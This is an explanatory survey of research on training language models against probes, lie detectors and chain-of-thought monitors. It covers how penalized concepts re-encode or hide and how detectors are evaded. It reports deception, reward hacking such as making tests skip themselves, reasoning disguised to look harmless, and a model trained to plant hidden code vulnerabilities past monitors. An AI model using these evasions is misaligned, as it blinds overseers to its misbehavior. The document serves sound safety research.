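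Surprisingly, DPO with a text classifier made toxicity harder to detect than DPO with a probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing pairs with a probe favors preserving the features the probe detects. The evidence for this is weak, since they describe their results as noisy and used a single seed. Fel and colleagues found no such drop in detectability when they used a text judge to choose pairs for Mistral and Llama. Their original probe had AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.87 after DPO, about the same as before.

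### Lies that the detector misses

Training can produce a model that evades a probe even when no gradient flows through the probe. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a setting where most human raters prefer a pleasing lie to the truth unless a detector warns them. Each of their roughly 65,000 examples has background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an executive asks about problems with an app that has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the deceptive answer denies that anything happened.

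The detector was a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fitted on 5% of the examples. Cundy and Gleave used it in training only to simulate raters' preferences for the other 95%. The simulated raters valued a truthful answer at 1, a detected lie at −1 and an undetected lie at 2, so they chose an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time.

With these values, a model that lies without regard to the detector earns 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t on average, where t is the share of lies the detector catches. This is less than the 1 it would earn for telling the truth whenever t is above one third. The detectors in the study caught between about 35% and 99.8% of lies, depending on how many false alarms Cundy and Gleave allowed, so indiscriminate lying always earned less on average than telling the truth. But a model that finds a kind of lie the detector misses earns 2 every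 time, so lying is still the best strategy unless the detector catches every kind of lie.

Whether training finds such lies depends on how much it explores. GRPO generates new answers throughout training and reinforces the successful ones. In some settings, its models gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time and evaded the detector. DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, so it has little opportunity to discover new kinds of lies, and its models were deceptive less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates.

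GRPO also produced honest models if the detector caught enough lies or if a strong KL penalty kept the model close to its starting point. The starting point matters because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already been through training that favors honesty, and Cundy and Gleave caution that the results may differ for a model without that training.

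## Where a penalized concept goes, and how to check

When a probe stops detecting a concept, the concept may have disappeared from the activations, or it may have moved somewhere the probe doesn't measure. Fel and colleagues study these possibilities using the strictest form of penalty, a projection that deletes the concept's direction from the activations. The later layers can then use the concept only if training finds another way to encode it.

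### How a deleted concept grows back

The simplest network they analyze is linear. An encoder W turns the input x into activations z = Wx. A projection P deletes the part of z along a direction a of length 1, and a head with weights w computes the output from the rest:

ŷ = w · PWx,  Pz = z − (a·z)a

The projection stays fixed while W and w continue to train. Each column of W lists how strongly one input feature enters each activation. Let Wₕ be the column for the unwanted concept h, and let δ = ŷ − y be the error on an example. Since w·Pz equals (Pw)·z, the head acts on the activations only through Pw. By the chain rule, the derivative of the average loss ½δ² is then

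∂L/∂Wₕ = (average of δ·h) · Pw

Pw has no component along a, so the old encoding gets no gradient. It stays in the encoder unchanged but has no effect on the head's output. A new encoding grows along Pw, the direction the head already uses for the other features. The rate of growth depends on the average of δ·h, which is large when knowing h would reduce the remaining error. The rate doesn't depend on how much of h already lies along Pw, so growth starts at the first step even after a perfect deletion.

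Suppose people rated how much each bird looks like a waterbird, and the background influenced their ratings, so that y = b + 0.5h. As before, b stands for the bird and h for the background, but here they vary independently. A network with z₁ = b, z₂ = h and w = (1, 0.5) fits the ratings perfectly. Deleting z₂ changes the output to b, so the error is −0.5h. The average of δ·h is −0.5 and Pw is (1, 0), so the gradient for the background's column is (−0.5, 0). A step of size 0.1 changes this column from (0, 1) to (0.05, 1). The first activation becomes b + 0.05h, and the loss drops from 0.125 to about 0.101.

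If training continues in small steps, the output returns to b + 0.5h, with z₁ at about 0.95b + 0.47h, so the bird and the background now share an activation. Finding the background's current direction and deleting that instead removes the background again, but it also removes more than a third of the bird's signal, leaving an output of about 0.63b.

The growth stops when the error no longer correlates with the concept. This happens once the network has recovered the concept, or if the other features can predict the labels equally well. In the Waterbirds experiments, the bird alone is enough to predict every label, so a network that learns to use it gets no further gradient toward rebuilding the background.

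Stopping early can help if the concept correlates with useful features. Fel and colleagues solve a simplified case in which the useful features explain 90% of the concept's variance. At first, the network both rebuilds the concept and gives more weight to those features. At the best stopping point, about 2% of the extra loss remains, while reliance on the concept has returned to only 53% of its original level. Without the correlation, reliance would have returned to about 85% by the time the loss was that low. Further training restores the full reliance in both cases.

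### Moved, erased or hidden

The growth along Pw is an example of re-encoding, in which the concept moves to a new direction that a new linear probe can find. Updating the penalized direction counters this if the updates come faster than the concept regrows. Fel and colleagues recomputed the direction every 50 steps in DINOv2, with a gradient × input penalty at the last layer. Worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first update and stayed there. When they updated only every 5,000 steps, the background's attribution grew back between updates.

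Erasure means that inputs with and without the concept produce the same activations, so no probe at that layer can tell them apart. In another DINOv2 run with gradient × input, the AUROC of new linear and nonlinear probes fell from 0.98 to 0.84. The nonlinear probe never beat the linear one by more than 0.02, which suggests that the network was losing information about the background rather than storing it in a more complicated form.

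The concept can also survive in a nonlinear code. Suppose a layer has the activations z₁ = c and z₂ = c·h, where c is another feature that is positive as often as it is negative. The points lie on a rising diagonal over water (h = 1), where z₂ = z₁, and on a falling diagonal over land (h = −1), where z₂ = −z₁. Both groups average (0, 0), so there is no difference between averages to penalize, and no linear probe can do better than a constant guess. But the sign of z₁·z₂ always matches h, so the background can still be recovered.

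Later layers can use such a code. Two ReLU units are enough to compute |z₁ + z₂|, which is 2|c| over water and 0 over land. A linear probe after these units can detect the background again.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is a formula that gives all classes of a concept the same average activation while changing the activations as little as possible. *LEACE* (2023) proves that these averages are equal if and only if no linear classifier can beat a constant guess. To show that equal averages are sufficient, the proof uses the fact that, for a linear predictor and a convex loss, replacing each activation with its class average can't raise the expected loss. If the averages are equal, the predictor then gets the same input for every class, so it can't do better than a constant guess. The theorem concerns only averages, so the spread of activations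 around them can still carry the concept.

Fel and colleagues applied LEACE to a middle layer of DINOv2 while the whole network continued to train. At that layer, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.44 for the background and a refitted linear probe had 0.59, but nonlinear probes stayed above 0.98. Within two layers, linear probes could detect the background again. Checking only the treated layer with a linear probe would have wrongly suggested that the background was gone.

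Removing nonlinear codes as well is largely an open problem, according to *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), which warns that nonlinear erasure functions may damage information unrelated to the concept.

A concept can be linearly readable within each class even when the average activation is the same with and without it. Suppose 80% of the pictures over water show waterbirds and 80% of those over land show landbirds. Let b be +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and let h be +1 for water and −1 for land. If an activation equals b − 0.6h after erasure, its average is 0 for both backgrounds. But among waterbirds alone it is 0.4 over water and 1.6 over land, so a threshold between those values separates the backgrounds perfectly.

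*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this conflict is unavoidable when the concept and the task label are associated. No erasure can equalize the averages both overall and within each label without also removing the linear signal for the task. In the paper's experiments on chest X-rays, LEACE left chest tubes detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The paper also points out that a fully trained linear probe must score exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE, so that score doesn't show whether the concept is detectable in new data. Evaluators should therefore test on new examples, both overall and within each label.

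### How often to refit

If a concept keeps moving, the obvious response is to find and delete its direction again. Fel and colleagues tried this in a small network that predicted a label from six useful features and one unwanted feature. The network had one ReLU block before the projection and one after it. They used R², the share of a feature's variation that a probe explains, to measure how well probes could read the unwanted feature.

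When they refitted the projection every 20 steps or less often, the feature regrew between refits in a form that a linear probe could read, with an R² of 0.90 to 0.93. Deleting it again then lowered the network's accuracy to about 0.50, below the 0.652 that a model could reach without the unwanted feature, because the deletion also removed useful features, as in the bird example.

With refits at least every 10 steps, the linear probe's R² was at most 0.014, but a nonlinear probe reached 0.99. Accuracy after a new deletion was 0.80, close to the best possible 0.806. The network was still using the feature about as much as before, but encoded it in a way that a linear probe could not detect and the projection could not remove.

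The linear encoding grows immediately because the later layers already read along Pw. The nonlinear one starts slowly, since strengthening it barely lowers the loss until a later layer can decode it, and learning to decode it helps little while it is weak. Frequent refits keep resetting the linear encoding while the nonlinear one accumulates. ReLU layers contain a weak version of the nonlinear encoding from the start, so training only has to strengthen it. A nonlinear probe had an R² of 0.98 immediately after the first deletion.

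The boundary between 10 and 20 steps comes from a single random seed and is not a general rule. In a separate set of five runs, refitting every 20 steps also led to a nonlinear code, but only after about 600 to 800 steps, so a shorter test would have missed it. The harmfulness experiments, which updated the probes after every step, showed little sign of such a code. A nonlinear probe improved on a linear one by only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC, about the same as without a harm penalty.

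### Five levels of monitoring

A claim that a concept is "still monitorable" depends on the monitor. Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels, each of which allows more of the original monitor to change:

| Monitor | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Original probe | The old monitor still works | The encoding has changed, or the concept is gone |
| Refitted linear probe, same layer | The layer encodes the concept linearly, perhaps in a new direction | The layer has a nonlinear code or no code |
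| Refitted nonlinear probe, same layer | The layer contains the information | Erasure at this layer is likely, but a stronger probe might succeed |
| Probe at another layer | The model encodes the concept there | The concept may be in a layer or form that nobody has tested |
| Separate model that reads the input or output | The concept is visible from outside | The model may still represent it internally |

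The results of the three probes are more informative together than separately. In the harmfulness experiments, the original probe failed after training with the direct gradient but a refitted linear probe succeeded, which indicates that the model re-encoded the concept. With LEACE, both linear probes failed but the nonlinear probe succeeded, which indicates that the model encoded the concept nonlinearly. If all three probes fail at the same layer, erasure is the most likely explanation.

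Finding a penalized concept at another layer doesn't necessarily show that it reaches the output. An image model's early layers, for example, will usually contain the background because it is in the picture. Finding the background again after the penalized layer is more worrying. Checking other layers with their original probes may not help, though. When Fel and colleagues penalized harmfulness at layer 19, the original probes for other layers also lost accuracy from about layer 6 onward.

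Measuring how far a direction has turned can't replace these tests. When Fel and colleagues used a frozen model's score as the reward for Mistral, the difference between average harmful and safe activations turned by about 50 degrees, but the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.84.

### Labels, and whether the model uses the concept

Refitting a probe requires correctly labeled examples. For harmful instructions, Libon and colleagues could reasonably reuse the answers labeled before training, since a person can usually recognize harm in the text. Lies are harder to label because the correct label depends on what the model believes.

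The performance of their dishonesty probes depended heavily on the examples. Refitted probes had an AUROC of about 0.99 on new examples of models that had been told to deceive. On MASK, where models lie under pressure, the same kind of probe reached only 0.69 to 0.72 after training. It had reached only 0.73 on the original model, so training didn't cause the low score. A score of 0.99 on models told to deceive therefore doesn't show that the probe would catch the kind of lies the training was meant to prevent.

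Wrong labels can also make a probe look better than it is. If graders miss a well-hidden type of lie and label it honest, a refitted probe can learn to give such lies low scores, and its AUROC on those labels could then be perfect.

Even a reliable probe shows only that the information is present. Libon and colleagues found that a refitted probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb" in an answer that was otherwise a harmless recipe. Fel and colleagues give a cleaner example in a small network. They removed the ReLU block after the projection, leaving a linear head that couldn't decode the nonlinear code. With refits every 10 steps, a nonlinear probe could still read the feature with an R² of 0.93, but the network couldn't use it and its accuracy fell to 0.50.

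Testing whether a network uses a concept requires an intervention. An evaluator can edit the input, as in the résumé experiments, or delete the concept's current direction inside the network and compare the remaining accuracy with the best accuracy possible without the concept. In the small network with frequent refits, the remaining accuracy was 0.80, above the 0.652 possible without the concept, so the network was still using the concept even though the linear probe had missed it.

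A failed probe is stronger evidence that the model doesn't use the concept if the probe is at least as flexible as the layers that follow. If a powerful probe can't recover the background from a layer's activations, a simpler classifier that receives only those activations probably can't either.

### A test protocol

The model's behavior has to be measured separately, because it can stay the same even when the penalty is low and a probe works. For a classifier, this means measuring accuracy on each combination of class and background. For a language model, it means grading answers to new harmful requests and to safe requests that sound harmful, with a grader that played no part in training.

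At least one detection tool should be kept out of training. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) supports this with experiments in which a network learned to hide demographic information from a classifier trained alongside it. The paper concludes that this classifier's score "cannot be trusted" and that developers should verify the result with a separately trained one, preferably on unseen data. Using the held-out tool to choose between checkpoints or penalty strengths would make it part of the optimization. It should also differ from the training probe in more than its random seed, for example by using other examples, another layer or a nonlinear classifier, because two nearly identical probes can miss the same information.

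Developers should also run some training well past the planned stopping point, repeating all five levels of monitoring along the way. Libon and colleagues trained for only 30 to 50 steps and left stronger optimization as an open question. In the longer harmfulness runs by Fel and colleagues, text quality broke down even where the original probe kept working.

Finally, the whole procedure needs to be run with several random seeds. If a form of evasion appears in one run out of five, the chance of missing it is 80% with one run, about half with three, and about 11% with ten.

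Even if small models pass these tests, large ones may not. The largest model that Fel and colleagues trained has 32 billion parameters, and they describe the effects on frontier models and full-scale training runs as an open question. They also don't claim that their list of outcomes is complete. A model could spread a concept across several layers or words, or combine it with more than one other feature. For example, suppose a layer has the activations c₁, c₂ and c₁·c₂·h, where c₁ and c₂ are independent and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The averages of the activations and the correlations between them are then the same for both backgrounds, so a probe that multiplies activations in pairs would not find h, although the product of all three equals h.

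## Should models be trained through the tools used to inspect them?

In early 2026, some AI safety researchers criticized Goodfire for developing ways to train models with interpretability tools, a goal the company explains in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. Their name for this practice comes from Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). Mowshowitz argues that developers should train a model only on its final output, never on the process behind it or on what a tool reveals about that process, because they need the tool to find out when the model misbehaves.

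The argument has five steps:

1. A tool for inspecting a model measures a proxy. A lie detector, for example, responds to activations that usually accompany lies, not to lying itself.
2. Training makes whatever change improves the measurement most easily.
3. It is often easier to change the measurement than the behavior.
4. Once that happens, a good reading is no longer evidence of good behavior.
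5. Developers have no other check that is as good.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

Mowshowitz was responding to an experiment by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They trained a reasoning model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating, for example by making the tests skip themselves. A second model read the first model's reasoning and lowered the reward if it revealed an intent to cheat. Early in training, this produced a more capable model that cheated no more than one trained without the monitor. Later, the model kept cheating but wrote reasoning that looked harmless.

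### Every training signal is a proxy

*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (Nanda, 2026) objects that all training relies on proxies. Developers reward answers that people or other models rate highly, but a high rating doesn't guarantee a good answer. Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, sees no reason in principle to allow training on behavior but forbid training on activations. Activations may even be the better signal when the reason for a behavior matters. A model that is honest only because it recognizes a test gives the same answers during the test as an honest model, so ratings can't distinguish them.

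*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) concludes from this that developers must choose which proxies to train on and which to keep for testing. (CoT stands for chain of thought, a model's written reasoning.) The researcher John Wentworth draws the opposite conclusion and also objects to training on human ratings, because such training rewards bad behavior that looks good.

Bronson Schoen, replying to Nanda, argues that the order of the checks matters. A developer who trains on outputs can still check the written reasoning, and then the activations. If the developer trains on the activations and the bad behavior seems to disappear, the model may have learned to disguise its activations, and the developer has no deeper level left to check.

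However, training only on outputs can also damage the other checks. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways this happens. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may generalize and make its reasoning look safe too. Safe-looking reasoning also makes safe outputs more likely, so rewarding the output reinforces the reasoning that came before it.

Activations can change in a similar way. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026) reviews an experiment from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, by Taufeeque and colleagues, in which models had to write a short program and could see the test it had to pass. The reward favored short programs, so the best strategy was to hardcode the expected answer. During training, the AUROC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. This happened even when no probe was part of the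 reward. The models also became more likely to describe the shortcut as acceptable, so they may no longer have represented it as deception. A new probe trained on this task still detected the shortcut perfectly. Leaving a tool out of training therefore doesn't guarantee that it will keep working.

### When hiding is the easier option

Nanda argues that a penalty can work even if it can be evaded. If the model has an acceptable way to do well, the penalty only has to make evasion a worse option than that.

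Suppose half of a model's attempts at a task are honest, 49% cheat openly, and 1% cheat in a way the tool misses. Honest attempts earn a reward of 1, open cheating earns 0 because of the penalty, and hidden cheating earns 1.1. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give the standard formula for the best possible result of training with a reward r and a KL penalty of strength β:

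π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

Here π₀(y) is the original probability of the answer y, and π\*(y) is its probability after training. With β = 0.1, open cheating almost disappears and hidden cheating rises to about 5%, so the model cheats far less than before. With β = 0.01, training can change the model much more, and hidden cheating makes up more than 99% of its attempts. These results resemble the OpenAI experiment, where moderate optimization helped and further optimization led to hidden cheating. If hidden cheating earned the same reward as honest work, it would stay at about 2% for either value of β.

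Whether a model learns to hide its behavior depends on the task as well as the tool. Taufeeque and colleagues found that strong KL and detector penalties made training substantially more likely to produce honest models. When both penalties were strong enough, the honest models passed as many tests as models that had no incentive to cheat.

In *RL-Obfuscation*, Gupta and Jenner instead rewarded a model for writing harmful text that a probe missed, so honest behavior earned no reward. When they ran identical text through the original and trained models, about 30% of the evasion remained. Training had therefore changed the activations in a way that helped the model evade the probe, even though no gradient flowed through the probe.

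Kaufmann and colleagues found a similar distinction for written reasoning, based on whether the reward for the output conflicts with the reward for the reasoning. If the output reward favors cheating and the reasoning reward penalizes any mention of it, the reasoning becomes less informative. They predict no such loss when the two rewards are unrelated or favor the same thing.

The OpenAI experiment may have made hiding unusually easy, because the monitor saw the model's reasoning but not its actions. Josh Levy points out that the model only had to change what it wrote in its reasoning, while a monitor that also saw the code might have made an honest solution the easier option. This is supported by an experiment at Anthropic, in which researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert hidden vulnerabilities into code. When a monitor saw only the final code, the model used its reasoning to devise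 sophisticated vulnerabilities. When the monitor also read the reasoning, the model used it to argue that the code was harmless. When training used both monitors at once, reasoning no longer helped the model succeed without alerting the monitor that read it.

### Keeping the reward away from what the tool reads

Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) agrees with Mowshowitz that the straightforward version of such training is almost certainly a bad idea for language models. But it argues that the human brain does something similar without the process immediately defeating itself. People feel good when they believe a distant friend is happy, so their internal reward depends on a belief.

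In Byrnes's simplified account, the brain stores beliefs and desires separately, updating beliefs by how well they predict what happens and desires by reward. A person therefore doesn't learn to believe that a friend is happy just because the belief feels good. In a language model, the same weights support both, so a reward for a low probe score can change the activations that the probe reads.

The separation prevents the reward from directly creating plans that avoid detection. But as Byrnes later noted in a correction, if a person or model happens to find such a plan, the reward still makes it more likely in the future.

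Scoring text with a frozen copy of the model, as Prasad and colleagues did, partly provides this separation, because training can't change the copy's activations. But the copy stops learning, so its activations may not represent a strategy that the trained model discovers later. In Byrnes's design, the beliefs keep improving. One proposal for doing this in a language model is to let the reward update only the parameters responsible for desires, but nobody knows whether such parameters exist or how to create them without making the model less capable.

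### Which checks remain

Nanda also doubts that interpretability tools are good enough to serve as the final test. In February 2026, Nanda did not trust any existing lie detector and considered the use of interpretability in Anthropic's safety reports experimental. Breaking a tool through training does little harm if the tool provided little evidence. The case for protecting these tools has since become stronger. In May, for example, natural language autoencoders revealed signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognized some tests without saying so.

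Nanda's other reply is that interpretability includes many tools, and they may not all fail together. For example, a nonlinear probe may work after a linear one has failed, as happened in some of the experiments by Fel and colleagues. Schoen worries less about what is possible than about what companies will do. He expects them to use any helpful training method until someone proves that it hides misbehavior, and he thinks they should instead have to show beforehand that it doesn't.

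*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* argues that developers may train on some measures as long as they hold back others that are uncorrelated with those. Following the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the post adds that developers shouldn't train on anything similar to the held-back measures. Two measures can be correlated because they miss the same misbehavior from the start, or because training against one also damages the other. To test for the second cause, researchers could train against one detector and measure how much worse the others become at detecting any misbehavior that remains.

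The post considers training on probes less risky than training on written reasoning. Developers can fit new probes to other layers or examples, but if a model stops writing down part of its reasoning, every monitor that reads the text will miss it. Written reasoning may still be uninformative even if developers don't train on it. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic notes that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could leave its deception out of the text.

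Researchers disagree about whether to update probes during training. Nanda worries that regular updates push the model toward activations that no probe can read, whereas if the probe is frozen, a new one will probably still work after training. A commenter replies that a model that has so far only moved a concept to a new linear direction may keep doing that. Experiments so far support both views. After Libon and colleagues' short training runs with updated probes, new linear probes still detected harm, but very frequent updates led to a nonlinear code in Fel and colleagues' small network.

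### Discarding flawed models or training against the test

A developer can also use the tool only to decide which models to release. Suppose 20 out of 100 training runs produce a flawed model, and the tool catches 15 of them with no false alarms. If the developer discards those 15, five of the remaining 85 models (5.9%) are flawed.

If the developer instead trains against the tool, each of the 15 flaws either disappears or becomes hidden. If half become hidden, an average of 12.5 out of 100 models are flawed, and the tool detects none of them.

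Training the 15 caught models against the tool is better than discarding them only if fewer than 5.9% of their flaws become hidden. Training adds these models to the 85 that passed, 5.9% of which are flawed, so the overall share of flawed models falls only if flaws are rarer among the added 15.

A second tool changes the comparison. Suppose it also catches 75% of flaws, independently of the first tool and including those that training has hidden:

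| Strategy | Models released | Flawed | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Discard with one tool | 85 | 5 | 5.9% |
| Train against one tool | 100 | 12.5 | 12.5% |
| Discard with both tools | 81.25 | 1.25 | 1.5% |
| Train against one, discard with the other | 90.6 | 3.1 | 3.4% |

Training against the first tool when a second is available leaves fewer flawed models than using the first alone to discard models. But if the second tool misses everything the first one misses, the share of flawed models stays at 12.5%, so the benefit depends on how independent the tools are.

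These calculations assume that training against the tool doesn't affect the 80 sound models or the five flaws that the tool already missed. They also assume that repeating a run gives an independent chance of success. If every run has the same underlying problem, discarding flagged models will mostly select models in which the tool misses it.

#### The cost of another run

Using one tool to discard models takes 100/85, or about 1.18, runs per released model, which is about 0.18 more than training against the tool. But it lowers the share of released models that are flawed by 6.6 percentage points. If releasing a flawed model instead of a sound one causes damage D, discarding is worthwhile when a run costs less than 0.375D. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* gives a hypothetical example in which each run costs $10 billion. At that price, discarding is worthwhile only if a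 flawed model would cause more than about $27 billion in damage.

The answer also changes if the developer can do only one training run and will release the model even if it fails the test. Training against the tool then lowers the chance of releasing a flawed model from 20% to 12.5%. But without this training, the tool would have flagged about three quarters of the flawed models.

#### A more pessimistic example

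*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) gives an example in which only 10% of models are aligned, meaning they have the intended goals. A misalignment test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, nine aligned and nine misaligned ones pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. MacDermott assumes that a small change to the weights can make any misaligned model pass. Training against the test would then make misaligned models pass without making them aligned, and a model that passes would have only about a 10% chance of being aligned.

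*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* replies that training could also produce more aligned models. By Bayes' rule,

odds(aligned | pass) = odds(aligned) · P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)

In MacDermott's example, this is 1/9 · 0.9/0.1 = 1. If training makes every model pass, the test provides no information and the last factor drops from 9 to 1. Training would then have to raise the share of aligned models from 10% to 50% to achieve the same result. According to the reply, this is possible if training against the test starts early, while the model's values are still forming and before it is capable enough to fake a good result.

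The reply also suggests that a good test is better used to identify and abandon training methods that produce flawed models than to discard individual models and try again. Discarding models achieves little if nearly all training methods produce flawed ones. MacDermott calculates that if 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned.

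### Changing the data, the run or the activations

Developers can also respond to what a tool finds without putting its score in the loss or the reward, for example by removing the training data responsible. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, studied OLMo 2 7B, a language model that had learned during DPO to comply with some harmful requests when they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. They averaged the difference in activations between complying and refusing over 150 such requests, then looked for training pairs in which the preferred and rejected responses differed in the same direction.

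Retraining without the 30,000 highest-ranked of the 378,000 pairs reduced harmful responses by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs instead reduced harmful responses by 78%, with slightly worse results on math problems. Ranking the data cost about $30 in computing time once the probe existed, compared with $500 for a language model judge, which also worked less well at this scale. People can read the selected pairs to check whether the probe has found a real problem. In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred response complied with a harmful or explicit request that the rejected one refused.

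Another option is to fix the tasks that reward bad behavior, as OpenAI did with tests that its model had learned to skip. Mowshowitz warns that this still applies indirect pressure, because if developers fix only the loopholes a monitor finds, the model may learn to use those the monitor misses. Baker and colleagues raise the same concern but found no evidence of the effect.

Developers can also resume training from an earlier version of the model whenever a test finds a problem. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* compares repeated removal of detected misbehavior to natural selection, because undetected misbehavior survives each round. In the screening example, a run that passes has a 5.9% chance of containing a hidden flaw. If ten stages of training each carry this risk and the flaws persist, the chance of at least one is 1 − (80/85)¹⁰, or about 45%. Going back still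 helps, since the chance would be 89% without the test, but a final model that has passed all ten tests is more likely to contain a flaw than a model that has passed one.

For models trained on interpretability tools, the post proposes evaluating the version from before this training and making it as widely available as the new one. That version still has readable activations, but evaluating it can't reveal problems that the later training introduced.

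#### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. The method deletes a concept's direction from the activations during fine-tuning to try to make the model learn the task without relying on that concept. After fine-tuning, the model runs without the deletion.

Suppose activation b represents the bird and activation h represents the background, and b = h in every training picture. Both output weights start at zero. Ordinary training raises each weight to 0.5, so a waterbird on land gets a score of 0 instead of 1. If h is deleted during training, the weight for b rises to 1 and the weight for h stays at zero. The waterbird on land then gets the correct score even when h is restored.

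Deleting the concept during training prevents the model from learning to rely on it, but does not remove reliance the model already has. If the weight for h had started at 0.4, it would have received no gradient, and the model would rely on the background again as soon as the deletion ended. The method also works only if the model can fit the labels another way. If the task requires the background, further training can lead the model to represent it in another direction.

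Nanda, who worked on the method, reports that it works to some extent. He expects such techniques to be most useful when a model could learn several lessons from its training data and developers want it to learn only one. An example is emergent misalignment, where a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behavior also behaves badly in other situations.

### Filtering the learning signal

Goodfire wants to make this kind of choice for every training example, an approach it calls intentional design. It describes a text that solves math problems in pirate speech. Training on many such texts teaches a model both, but a developer may want it to learn only the math.

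Goodfire uses the directions from a sparse autoencoder to estimate what a text would teach a model. For each direction, it multiplies the code by the inner product of the direction and the loss gradient at each token, then averages over the text. If the math direction has a code of 2 and an inner product of 0.3 at some token, it contributes 0.6 there, while a pirate speech direction with a code of 3 and an inner product of 0.4 contributes 1.2. A person, or a language model given written principles, could then decide which changes to keep.

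Deleting the pirate directions from the gradient eventually fails because the model learns to represent pirate speech in another way. Goodfire instead looks for methods that remove the reason to learn the unwanted concept, a principle it calls "not fighting backprop".

Bhalla and colleagues, who also work at Goodfire, compare several such methods. In inoculation prompting, the training prompts include an instruction that asks for the unwanted behavior. Suppose half of the training answers use pirate speech, but the model uses it only 1% of the time. Ordinary training would raise the rate to 50%. If an instruction to speak like a pirate half the time already raises it to 50%, the model has little left to learn about pirate speech. Once the instruction is removed after training, the rate should return to about 1%. Steering achieves something similar by shifting the activations toward the concept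 during training, so the weights don't have to change to produce it.

Reward shaping subtracts a multiple of a concept's score s from the reward r, giving r − λs. Data filtering removes examples or words that express the concept. In the earlier example, hidden cheating earned 0.1 more than honest work. Subtracting 0.1 from the reward for hidden cheating would remove this advantage, but only if the score can detect hidden cheating.

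To test the methods, Bhalla and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B traits such as overconfidence and cheerfulness. For 5% of the training prompts, they used responses that showed the trait, and in DPO these were the preferred responses. All four methods could substantially reduce the traits, although removing individual words was less reliable for broad traits. The researchers knew what to look for because they had added the traits. In ordinary data, a filter can remove only what the tools identify, and the model can still learn anything they miss.

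Goodfire also proposes using different tools for training and testing. Training requires fast tools, such as sparse autoencoders, but developers can test a finished model with much slower ones. These include models that answer questions about activations and AI agents that spend a long time investigating a model. Goodfire acknowledges that tools built on the same assumptions about how networks represent concepts may fail together, and that all of its proposed solutions are still hypothetical.

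### What AI developers do

AI developers' published policies mostly concern written reasoning. OpenAI recommends against strong optimization pressure on the reasoning of its most advanced models. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, advises developers in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) to avoid training reasoning to "look nice", all else being equal. It also recommends that they publish tests of how well monitors can understand a model's reasoning. The brief describes such monitoring as fragile and only one of several layers of protection, because it can miss harm that doesn't require complex reasoning.

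OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains directly on a model's reasoning by teaching the model to imitate reasoning that refers to safety rules. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* considers this less risky than penalizing bad thoughts, because the reasoning and the answer are trained toward the same goal. Schoen objects that OpenAI has not shown that the reasoning remains informative after this training.

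Developers have also trained on reasoning by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to the training signal and went unnoticed for a long time. A separate error had already affected fewer episodes near the end of Opus 4.6's training. For Opus 4, the cause seems to have been unclear priorities rather than a technical error.

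OpenAI reported a similar accident in which a grader that could see the reasoning scored 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* explains why a good average score on monitoring tests may not show whether this did harm. If the grader penalized only the rare episodes in which the model wrote about misaligned goals, the model could learn to leave out just those goals, while the rest of its reasoning and the average score would look the same. OpenAI staff told the reviewer they considered this unlikely but could not share their reasons.

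Training on activations may also become more common. In February 2026, Nanda expected leading companies not to adopt it soon because it would complicate their training software, though a commenter estimated the changes would take a few days. In July, Goodfire opened a private beta of Silico, a platform for training language models, and presented a reproduction of its method for reducing hallucinations with probe rewards.
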